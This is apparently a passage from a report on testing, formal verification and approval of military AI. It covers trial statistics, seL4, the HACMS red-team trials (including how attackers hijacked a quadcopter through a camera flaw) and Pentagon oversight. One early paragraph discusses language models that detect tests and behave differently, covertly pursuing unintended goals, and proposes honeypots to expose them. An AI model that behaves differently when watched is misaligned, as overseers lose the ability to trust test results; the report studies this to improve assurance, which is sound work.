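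An enemy can deliberately make a system fail more often in combat than it did in testing. Suppose a detector misses one vehicle in 1,000 on a test range because of an unusual pattern of mud. If the enemy discovers this and paints the pattern on every vehicle, the detector may miss nearly all of them.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a similar effect in games. A language model writes a program that imitates the rules of a game, and random tests compare the imitation with the real game. If a rule matters in a share *r* of the tests, the probability that *N* tests all miss an error in it is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. When *r* is 0.1%, 300 tests miss the error 74% of the time. A planning program that relies on the imitation then steers towards positions where the imitation is wrong, so the error matters far more in play than in the random tests.

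The paper's remedy is to test in situations that competent players reach instead of random ones. An army could similarly test its systems against people who are trying to win.

A language model is also harder to test if it can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) therefore suggests that operational tests could include "real-world honeypots", situations designed to expose a model that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also recommends starting with unclassified information, in case the model is pursuing such goals.

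### When one model does many tasks

Trials also have to be independent. If a detector finds the target in all of 300 photographs, that rules out a failure rate of 1% or more only if each photograph is an independent trial. If the photographs come from ten flights, and all the pictures from a flight share the same light and terrain, the testers may have only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

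A general-purpose language model creates the same problem. It can translate a report, compare routes or draft an order, and its success depends partly on the task. Results from 300 prompts about ten tasks may therefore say little about its performance on an eleventh. To rule out a 1% failure rate separately for each of 50 staff tasks, an army would need 299 trials without a failure per task, or 14,950 in total.

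*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine language models on military decisions, makes the related criticism that tests which leave out legal and ethical limits create false confidence in systems that may break those limits. Its designers have an interest in finding fault with rival tests, but the criticism is sound, because good answers to tactical questions don't show that a system will answer legal ones well.

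Asking each question once is not enough either, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran fixed prompts 100 times at each temperature setting. Every model failed some of the time, and no temperature removed the failures. One to three runs could easily miss them. If a model fails on 2% of runs of a prompt, the chance of seeing no failures is 94% with three runs and 13% with 100.

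Very large tests are possible when a computer can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million evaluations for each template, a school mathematics problem in which the details change. On one template, the failure rates of three models ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%, differences that a test of a few hundred questions would not detect. Even a million evaluations without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of up to about one in 190,000, at a stricter confidence level than the 95% used above.

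The paper uses importance sampling to reduce the number of trials. Testers sample more of the inputs where failures are concentrated, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This reduces the number of trials most when failures are highly concentrated. Attack plans are harder to test this way because officers would have to grade each answer.

### When the system changes

A record without failures applies only to the version of the system that produced it. In its 2023 study, the National Academies committee observed that most AI models do not learn in the field. They change when developers retrain them, so the assumption that a system is stable can hold between updates. But witnesses told the committee that performance "could change significantly with every update", and retraining requires regression testing, in which testers check that the new version can still do what the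 old one did.

If an army updated a model every week and repeated 2,995 trials each time, it would need about 156,000 trials a year. The committee expected that later versions would usually need shorter tests, depending on how much had changed. Shortening the tests is reasonable for conventional software, because programmers can often show which parts an update affects. It is riskier for a trained model, because retraining can change parameters throughout the model. The versions of Claude that Vals AI compared behaved very differently from one another.

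AI agents strain every one of these assumptions. An agent carries out a task in many steps, calling other programs as it goes. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They identified eight assumptions that established methods make about the system under test, and grouped them under four properties:

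- specifiability, meaning that people can state what the system should do;
- stability, meaning that the system in service behaves like the one they tested;
- composability, meaning that tests of the parts support conclusions about the whole;
- supervisability, meaning that people can monitor and correct it.

They argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions. An agent could therefore meet every testing requirement without giving good reason to expect the same behaviour in service. This conclusion concerns the logic of testing and does not measure how often agents fail.

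Composability matters because testing a task in stages can take far fewer trials than testing it whole. Suppose an agent can cause a disaster only by making three mistakes in succession. If testers show that each mistake happens less than 10% of the time once the previous one has occurred, the probability of disaster is below 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 39 clean trials per stage, or 117 in all, compared with 2,995 for the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses an estimate of this kind, which statisticians call multilevel splitting. Testing in stages loses this advantage if the agent can reach the disaster by a route the testers did not list, or if they start a stage from a situation unlike those the agent would create.

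### Testing in stages

Military testers traditionally work in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether equipment meets its technical specifications. Operational testing then has ordinary crews use it in conditions as close to combat as possible. The National Academies committee found that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but failed for AI, because developers continually retrain the models after fielding them.

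In 2023 the Air Force's tests of AI were largely improvised. A Pentagon test official told a committee that his office had no proven test designs for AI, and asked how much testing would be enough. The committee backed the office's proposal for a short operational test before each substantial update to a system that could contribute to lethal effects.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* keeps the two stages but repeats testing throughout a model's life. Only models that had seemed reliable and controllable in development would go on to operational tests, which avoids some expensive field trials. The order of the stages does not change how many failure-free trials are needed to support a claim.

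Testers can also run fewer trials by deciding after each one whether to continue. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method, sequential testing, for the American military during the Second World War. Suppose testers want to accept systems that fail 0.1% of the time and reject those that fail 1% of the time, with about a 5% risk of each mistake. Under Wald's rule, they accept after 326 clean trials, or after 581 if there has been one failure. They reject if two failures occur in the first 185 trials. The method saves the most trials on bad systems, since a system that fails 5% of the time would reach its second failure after about 40 trials on average.

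### Simulation and live exercises

Simulation can quickly produce billions of test hours, but the results apply to the simulated weapon. A thousand computers, each running a model of a weapon at 1,000 times real speed, would complete three billion hours in about four months. If the simulation leaves out a kind of interference that disables the real weapon, more simulated hours will never reveal it. To show by experience that the simulation leaves out nothing that would cause a failure once in a billion hours, testers would still need billions of hours with the real weapon.

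In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert describe how hard it is to build a simulation that decision-makers can trust. The Pentagon needed one for the F-35 fighter because some combat scenarios were too dangerous or expensive to fly. Its developers underestimated the task, abandoned the first design and started again. The second version succeeded and allowed the aircraft to enter full-rate production, but by then manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft. Problems that testers then found cost more to fix than they would have earlier.

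Schmidt and Guertin have both directed the Pentagon's operational test office, so readers might expect them to defend live testing. The F-35 case supports their argument about cost and delay, but it also shows that a good simulation can reveal faults that no test range could.

Live exercises include real radios, weather and crews, but they provide few trials. Schmidt and colleagues report that the services often cut large joint exercises to save time or money, and that troops have discovered only in the field that a drone could not connect to a Navy ship, though each connection may have worked in its own laboratory. Even a large exercise cannot reproduce some wars, which was part of David Parnas's objection to the American missile shield. Systems in which a person and a machine share the work are the hardest to test, because the testers must sample people as well as situations. Passing 299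 trials with one expert crew does not establish that other crews can use the system.

The two methods work best together. Testers can run thousands of simulated trials to find the conditions under which failure seems most likely, then use their few live trials to check the simulation's results under those conditions.

### Red teams and monitoring after fielding

Red teams test how a system handles inputs chosen by an enemy. They search for weaknesses instead of sampling ordinary use, so they can find in a day a fault that random trials would miss for years. For the same reason, the trial formula doesn't apply to their results. If a red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the system has resisted those people using those methods, but the chance of a successful attack could still be above 1%, since a more skilled team might succeed on its first attempt.

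Monitoring systems after they are fielded tests them under the most realistic conditions. The National Academies committee wanted fielded systems to record what their sensors received and how their models responded, so that developers could detect a decline in performance and retrain the models. It noted that some developers of self-driving cars save data mainly from moments when the software and the driver disagree, so people have less to examine. An army could do the same by running a new model alongside its analysts without showing them its output. But forward units often lack the bandwidth to send such data back, especially in a crisis.

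On Project Maven, one developer's tools cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours by testing it on images held back from training. But the committee found that such tools mostly measured the accuracy of image-recognition models in isolation and did not yet cover the larger systems that used them.

Records of past strikes could also supply many trials, though errors would be found only after the strikes had happened. If investigators established what was at each of the 13,000 American targets in Iran, they could measure an error rate of one in 1,000 fairly well.

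## What mathematical proof can establish

Testing cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, because nobody can run it for long enough. Formal verification avoids this problem by using a mathematical proof to cover every permitted input at once. The proof needs a specification, which defines the permitted inputs and the acceptable outputs for each, and a model of the program, which describes mathematically what each instruction does. The proof shows that, in the model, every permitted input produces an acceptable output.

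The Patriot's clock provides a small example. Each tick came out about 0.0000000954 seconds short. Suppose an invented specification requires the total error to stay below 0.05 seconds in any run of up to 14 hours, or 504,000 ticks. The error grows with every tick, so it can never exceed

504,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.048 seconds.

That one line covers all 504,000 readings of the clock. The same proof fails for a run of 100 hours because the error reaches 0.34 seconds. An engineer who attempted it would have found the fault. But a designer who expected missile batteries to move every few hours could have specified a maximum run of 14 hours and proved the program correct without making the soldiers at Dhahran any safer.

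### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the memory, the processor and what every other program on the machine may do, so a fault in it can affect everything else. seL4 is a very small kernel from Australia, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the C code always behaves as the specification requires. The proof rules out crashes and unsafe operations inside the kernel. The developers believed it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

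The researchers wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, of which about 12 went into verifying the kernel. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would take about 16,000 person-years, and large programs are probably harder to verify per line than small ones.

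Language models may reduce the work needed to write proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies them to proving theorems about seL4. Their tendency to invent things matters less in this work than in a military headquarters, because a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow.

*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) lists the assumptions on which the proof depends. The hardware, the assembly code and the code that starts the machine must be correct, and the compiler must correctly translate C into machine instructions. Some of these assumptions later became unnecessary. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports a proof that the translated code behaves as the C code specifies, and another that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what.

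The hardware assumption is harder to remove. A faulty chip like the one that turned zeros into 2s at NORAD in June 1980 would violate it. So could Spectre, a processor flaw that leaks data through differences in timing, which the original proof did not model.

### The HACMS trials

In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began applying formal methods to vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. A red team first attacked four vehicles running their original software, then repeated its attacks on the new code after each phase, according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association.

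One of the vehicles was a small quadcopter of a type popular with hobbyists. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the attackers broke into the original version through an unpatched flaw in its video camera. They overwrote the encryption keys that protected its radio link, took control and flew the aircraft back to their own base.

Engineers then rebuilt the software. They designed a language, Ivory, for writing flight-control code and used seL4 to isolate the aircraft's programs from one another. The red team had the design documents, the source code and the finished programs, far more information than most real attackers would have, but still could not take over the rebuilt quadcopter.

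The trials moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. Much of its software was impractical to rewrite, so the engineers put code they did not trust into separate compartments. They gave the red team control of the compartment that ran the camera and challenged it to reach the rest of the system. The red team could crash the camera software but could not break out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* calls this technique a "cyber-retrofit" and compares it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. This technique is probably the most useful result for armed forces, which own a lot of old software and have the resources to verify very little of it.

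A red team's failure is weak evidence of security by itself, but here it supports a proof that had already ruled out some kinds of attack. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* claims that formal methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities". Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, told Big Think more modestly that parts of the software were functionally correct and that certain kinds of bug were absent. Her claim is the accurate one, because no proof about code can prevent someone from jamming the radio or stealing a password. The proofs also did not cover the choice of targets, so a helicopter that nobody can hijack may still attack the wrong building.

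The methods have spread slowly. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry have adopted the tools. According to Fisher, the programme's success led Congress to direct the Pentagon to study them, but not to use them.

### Proving something about a neural network

A neural network is a simple program in one respect. It multiplies numbers, adds them and applies a few fixed functions, so a mathematical model of it is easy to write. If *f* is the network, the verification problem is to show that

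for every *x* in a region *X*, *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*.

The most common fixed function is relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two relu units,

*y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*),

and try to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. Both relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*) lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This is true but too weak. The method allows for both units reaching 1 together, which cannot happen, because one does so only at *x* = 1 and the other only at *x* = −1.

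Splitting the region solves the problem.

| Part of the region | relu(*x*) | relu(−*x*) | *y* | Upper bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* from 0 to 1 | *x* | 0 | *x* | 1 |
| *x* from −1 to just below 0 | 0 | −*x* | −*x* | 1 |

The two parts cover the whole region, so *y* never exceeds 1.

A larger network may have many units that simple bounds cannot prove to be always on or always off. Each such unit can double the number of cases to check, so *n* of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. With 50 units there could be about 10¹⁵ cases, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about 36 years. With 300 units there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases.

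*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method can avoid this growth in every case. NP-complete here means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can always quickly find one or rule one out. The proof relies on the fact that a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and engineers can build a network whose outputs reach certain values only if such a choice exists. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have looked for a method like that since the 1970s without success.

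The result concerns the worst case, and many useful cases are easier. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the Reluplex verifier lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, corrects the inconsistency as it works, and splits a unit only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs describing the positions and movement of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One property they checked was that a network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

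Katz and colleagues claimed that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. That result is now out of date. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

### How far verifiers have come

Researchers now compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Three verifiers settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu questions, with less than two minutes allowed per question. For 47 of these, they found a counterexample, which showed that the prototype networks did not have the property being checked.

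The next table shows the winner's results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
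| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall score of 94% is weak evidence about military use, because a third of the questions concerned one small task in sorting sentences. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard the questions about it are to settle. VGG16 has 138 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but some of the questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, a newer design, have about 70,000 parameters, and the winner left 77 questions about them unsettled. Those questions allowed every colour value in an image to change by at most one step in 255, which a person could hardly see.

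The object detector is the closest match to a system that looks for vehicles in drone footage. Its designers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and its images measure 52 by 52 pixels. A frame of high-definition video has over 700 times as many pixels.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list two such classifiers for a standard set of small photographs, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps on a 255-step scale. They label about 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, while ordinary classifiers exceed 95%. A verifier could prove for only about 35% of the photographs that the label was correct and would stay the same under such changes. An army would not want a target detector with such low accuracy, even if its stability could be proven.

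Proving properties of language models is even harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The researchers tried to certify that a tiny change in the numbers that represent a text would not change the next word or word fragment the model predicts. They succeeded for 40% of 50 samples at a change of 0.002. Even these certificates are not quite proofs, because they depend on an estimate multiplied by a safety factor of 2. The researchers chose that factor because it eliminated the wrong certificates they had found by sampling. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, or 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Each certificate also covers only one predicted word or word fragment, while a plan of attack contains thousands of words.

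Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. Under the rules, a claimed proof stands unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the other verifiers had little chance of exposing a mistake because the task's designers had already removed nearly every question with an easily found counterexample.

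The seL4 proof is more trustworthy than these because Isabelle checked every step. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check, but describe this as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second without a recorded error.

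### No formula for a surrender

Faster computers and better verifiers will shrink these gaps, but they will not supply the specification. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can express "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers. The inputs from a camera are pixel colours, and nobody has a formula that picks out every image of a combatant or of a surrendering soldier.

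Most of the image questions in the competition avoid the problem. The region *X* is a single photograph plus every small alteration of it, and the set *Y* is every output that keeps the label the same. The proof shows that nearly identical images receive the same label. If a detector labels an ambulance as a rocket launcher, the proof shows only that slightly altered versions of that photograph will get the same wrong label, and it does not cover photographs outside *X*.

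Some researchers define the region with a second network that generates images. In one task from the competition, the second network generates a camera view of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether the predicted distance is close to the chosen one. The winner settled 20 of these 21 questions, 12 of them with a counterexample. This comes closer to what a user wants to know, but a proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it does not apply to snow if the network never generates snow.

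The law of war protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. An engineer could define this as "both hands above the shoulders for two seconds" and perhaps prove that a weapon will not fire whenever its software measures that posture. This definition would exclude a wounded man who cannot lift his arms and include a fighter passing ammunition up to a window. Adding conditions to handle these cases would create new exceptions. Whether someone is a combatant can also depend on facts that no image contains, such as whether a man with a rifle is guarding sheep or a military headquarters.

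Proofs can help enforce limits that people know how to write down. Engineers could try to prove that a weapon never fires outside a set area, after a set time or without a command. The guarantee about the area would depend on the weapon having accurate position data, so an enemy who fed it a false position could cause it to fire outside the area even though the proof was valid.

### Smith: a proof connects a program to a model

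The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith described the general difficulty long before anyone verified a neural network. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, he argued that people should not feel safer even if somebody proved a launch-on-warning system correct.

He began by observing that every computer system works with a model of its surroundings, and every model leaves things out. A traffic light that detects cars by their metal will miss many bicycles. Models must leave things out, because nobody could calculate with every detail of the world. But the computer acts in the world itself, including the parts that the model omits.

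Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world. A proof of correctness shows that the two agree, so Smith preferred to call it a proof of "relative consistency". It does not test whether the model fits the world, and he argued that no theory of that fit existed. A proof would not have prevented the false alarm caused by the moonrise in 1960, because neither the program nor its specification would have accounted for the moon.

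Smith's simplest example is a program that splits a number *C* into two factors. The specification requires numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. A program that answers 1 and 14 when given 14 meets this specification. If the programmer forbids the number 1, the program can still meet it by answering −1 and −14.

Everyday objects are harder to specify completely. A refrigerator could meet a specification to keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees and still throw objects across the room when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator could also violate that specification because a customer put a running toaster inside. Buyers and builders fill such gaps with common sense, which a proof cannot use.

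Smith wrote that verification could handle programs of up to several hundred lines. seL4 has since exceeded that limit many times over, but his main argument does not depend on program size. He also accepted that attempting a proof is useful, because it forces designers to state their assumptions and often uncovers mistakes. He thought some subjects, such as stock in a warehouse, were regular enough to model well, while situations involving deliberate human action were not. By that standard, ACAS Xu's task is relatively easy to model, while recognising surrender is very hard.

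Smith argued that a person with a few seconds to decide on a nuclear launch should cause as much unease as a machine, because people also rely on partial models. He thought a proof could at best supplement long experience with a system in its real setting, and that a simulation could not replace that experience because it is also only a model. Since nobody can gain experience of nuclear war, he suggested that governments use treaties to slow their weapons down.

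### Fetzer and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument about the computer itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He concluded that a proof can never guarantee what a program will do when it runs, because the proof concerns an abstract machine that follows its rules by definition. A real computer is a physical object, and only observation can show that it behaves like the abstract one.

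Ten computer scientists, including Leveson, responded with an angry letter to the journal, saying that Fetzer had misunderstood the aims of program verification. But people in the field did hold the view he criticized. In 1969 Tony Hoare, one of its founders, had written that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text. Klein, in *Correct OS kernel?*, still describes programs as "just mathematics in the end".

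A stronger reply is that Fetzer's argument applies to all engineering. Bridge calculations also describe idealised steel, and engineers use them because tests have shown how closely real steel matches the ideal. Manufacturers can test processors the same way, in very large numbers. The seL4 researchers in effect accepted Fetzer's logic when they listed the hardware among their assumptions, and they then removed some of the other assumptions.

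That reply works less well against Smith. Copies of a processor design should behave alike, so tests of one are informative about the rest, while two battlefields may have little in common. Ladkin (1996) agrees in *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith, that failures like the moonrise alarm deserve concern, and notes that engineers learned of some subtle failures only through experience.

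Proof is still valuable because it leaves fewer things for people to check by other means. For seL4, the remaining things include a processor and 1,200 lines of start-up code, which engineers can test. For a weapon that must spare soldiers who surrender, they would include the definition of surrender. An army could check that definition only by comparing the weapon's decisions with the judgement of people who knew what the soldiers were doing.

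## Who decides that a system is fit for use

Tests and proofs can show how often a system fails or which failures are impossible, but people still have to decide whether that is good enough. In the United States, no single official makes this decision. A new weapon goes through tests by its developer and by military crews, a policy review if it is autonomous enough, and a legal review.

### The steps to approval

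| Step | Who judges | Evidence required | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental tests | Contractor and programme office | Results measured against the technical specification | Whether the specification describes the real need |
| Operational tests | Military testers, with a Pentagon director overseeing large programmes | Trials with ordinary crews in realistic conditions | What counts as realistic, and whether a bad result should stop production |
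| Directive 3000.09 review | Three senior officials | Tests against an adapting enemy, plus training and operating procedures | How rare failures must be, and how much human control is enough |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | The weapon's design, intended use and expected effects | How many wrong hits would make a weapon unlawful |

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, amid complaints that the armed services were too lenient with weapons they wanted to buy. By law, a major weapon programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until operational tests are complete and the office's director has reported on them to Congress. The report need not be favourable, so a defence secretary can order full production of a weapon that the director considers ineffective. The rule covers only large programmes. The Pentagon buys much of its AI as software or as a yearly service,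 which the rule usually does not cover unless the director chooses to oversee it.

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Developers must show that the weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise stops or seeks an operator's input. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for testing in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could do, and the officials decide whether a given result, such as 299 trials without a failure, meets that standard.

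The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. That exemption would probably cover the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Decision-support software such as Maven appears to fall outside the directive because it recommends targets but does not attack them. The senior officials would therefore not have had to review any system involved in the strike on the school at Minab.

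Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether it belongs to a banned class, causes needless suffering or is inherently indiscriminate. For an autonomous weapon, the last question depends on test results, because a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians cannot be aimed at soldiers. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so if 5% of a weapon's attacks hit the wrong target, a lawyer has to judge whether the weapon is unlawful in itself or commanders can use it lawfully in places with few civilians. The United States is not a party to the 1977 treaty that requires these reviews, but carries them out under its own policy.

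### Whether the directive changed in 2026

As of mid-November 2026, the Pentagon seems not to have publicly announced a new version of Directive 3000.09. In July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but not to announce the change publicly.

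Other guidance did change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new edition of the joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved the edition in April 2026 but did not publish it. A new chapter on the future envisages a move from people starting each action to AI starting actions while people monitor them. It also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas.

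The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the chapter, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. But a system in which AI starts an attack and a person only monitors it would need much stronger evidence of reliability because, as in the Patriot's automatic mode, the attack goes ahead if the person isn't paying attention.

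### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half and gave it seven days to do so, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. In his order, he described the lost functions as redundant and not required by law. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The services can still test those programmes themselves, but no outside office now checks whether the tests are hard enough.

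Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The board therefore cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it, though there is no public sign that it has done so.

The strategy also requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. That is a short time for testing, but it may be enough. To rule out a 1% failure rate on each of 50 staff tasks, testers would need the 14,950 clean trials calculated earlier, or about 500 a day. If an officer took ten minutes to mark each answer, ten or eleven officers could keep up by working eight hours every day. The larger obstacle is finding those officers and repeating the tests whenever a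 developer releases another model.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the one-month target and also called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum neither named an office to check for these qualities nor funded the work. The memorandum did order standard testing methods and a reserve of outside technical experts, both of which would help if Congress funded them. The faster schedule has not always led to faster delivery. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

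The Responsible AI Division is one office that might do the checking, as its job is to build trust in the Pentagon's AI through testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counted 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon. The division had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

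GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a report by NPR, gives some of the answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles.
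- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service.

Ten projects out of hundreds is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The answers are about procedure, so they don't show whether the systems work. The six who reported risks may have been the most careful. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because a model's performance can decline after fielding without obvious signs.

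The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. The director of the GAO review told NPR that the principles are only a memo. The January strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible", which according to GAO now includes using models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

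A Pentagon instruction on software development that took effect in September treats AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record which model and version they used. An equivalent rule for targeting would require officers to treat each target recommendation as unverified until they had checked it against another source.

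### The case that delay costs lives

Hegseth said at SpaceX in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He complained about staffing and committee cycles that last months or years.

Delay can kill people, as when the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late. Today, soldiers without a working counter-drone weapon are exposed to drone attacks while they wait for one. A November 2026 memo from Hegseth is meant to shorten the long approval process for these weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

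Slow approval can also make a system less reliable. War on the Rocks reports that certifying software as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while developers update frontier models every few months. By the time the Pentagon approves a model, several better versions might exist.

Whether a particular test is worth the delay depends on quantities that officials could try to estimate. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *q* the chance that the test would find it, *H* the number of people the fault would otherwise kill, *L* the number who die in each month without the system, and *t* the length of the test in months. Counting only deaths, the test is worthwhile if

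*p* × *q* × *H* > *L* × *t*.

Suppose a counter-drone laser would save two lives a month and testing it would take six months, so 12 people would die during the wait. If there is a 20% chance of a fault that would kill 30 people, and the test would find it 70% of the time, the test saves 4.2 lives on average, so the army should field the laser at once. If the system instead chooses targets for a whole air campaign and a fault could kill 500 people, the same test saves 70 lives on average, so the army should test first. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that suits counter-drone weapons may be wrong for targeting software.

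Hegseth offered no such estimates, and he applied his argument to military AI in general. The calculation also leaves out a third option of fielding a system early for limited uses, such as a laser at a base with no friendly aircraft nearby, while continuing to test it for other uses.

### The Anthropic dispute

The most public argument about whether a military AI system was fit for use was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put a frontier model on classified American networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

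Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection to surveillance rested mostly on democratic values rather than reliability.

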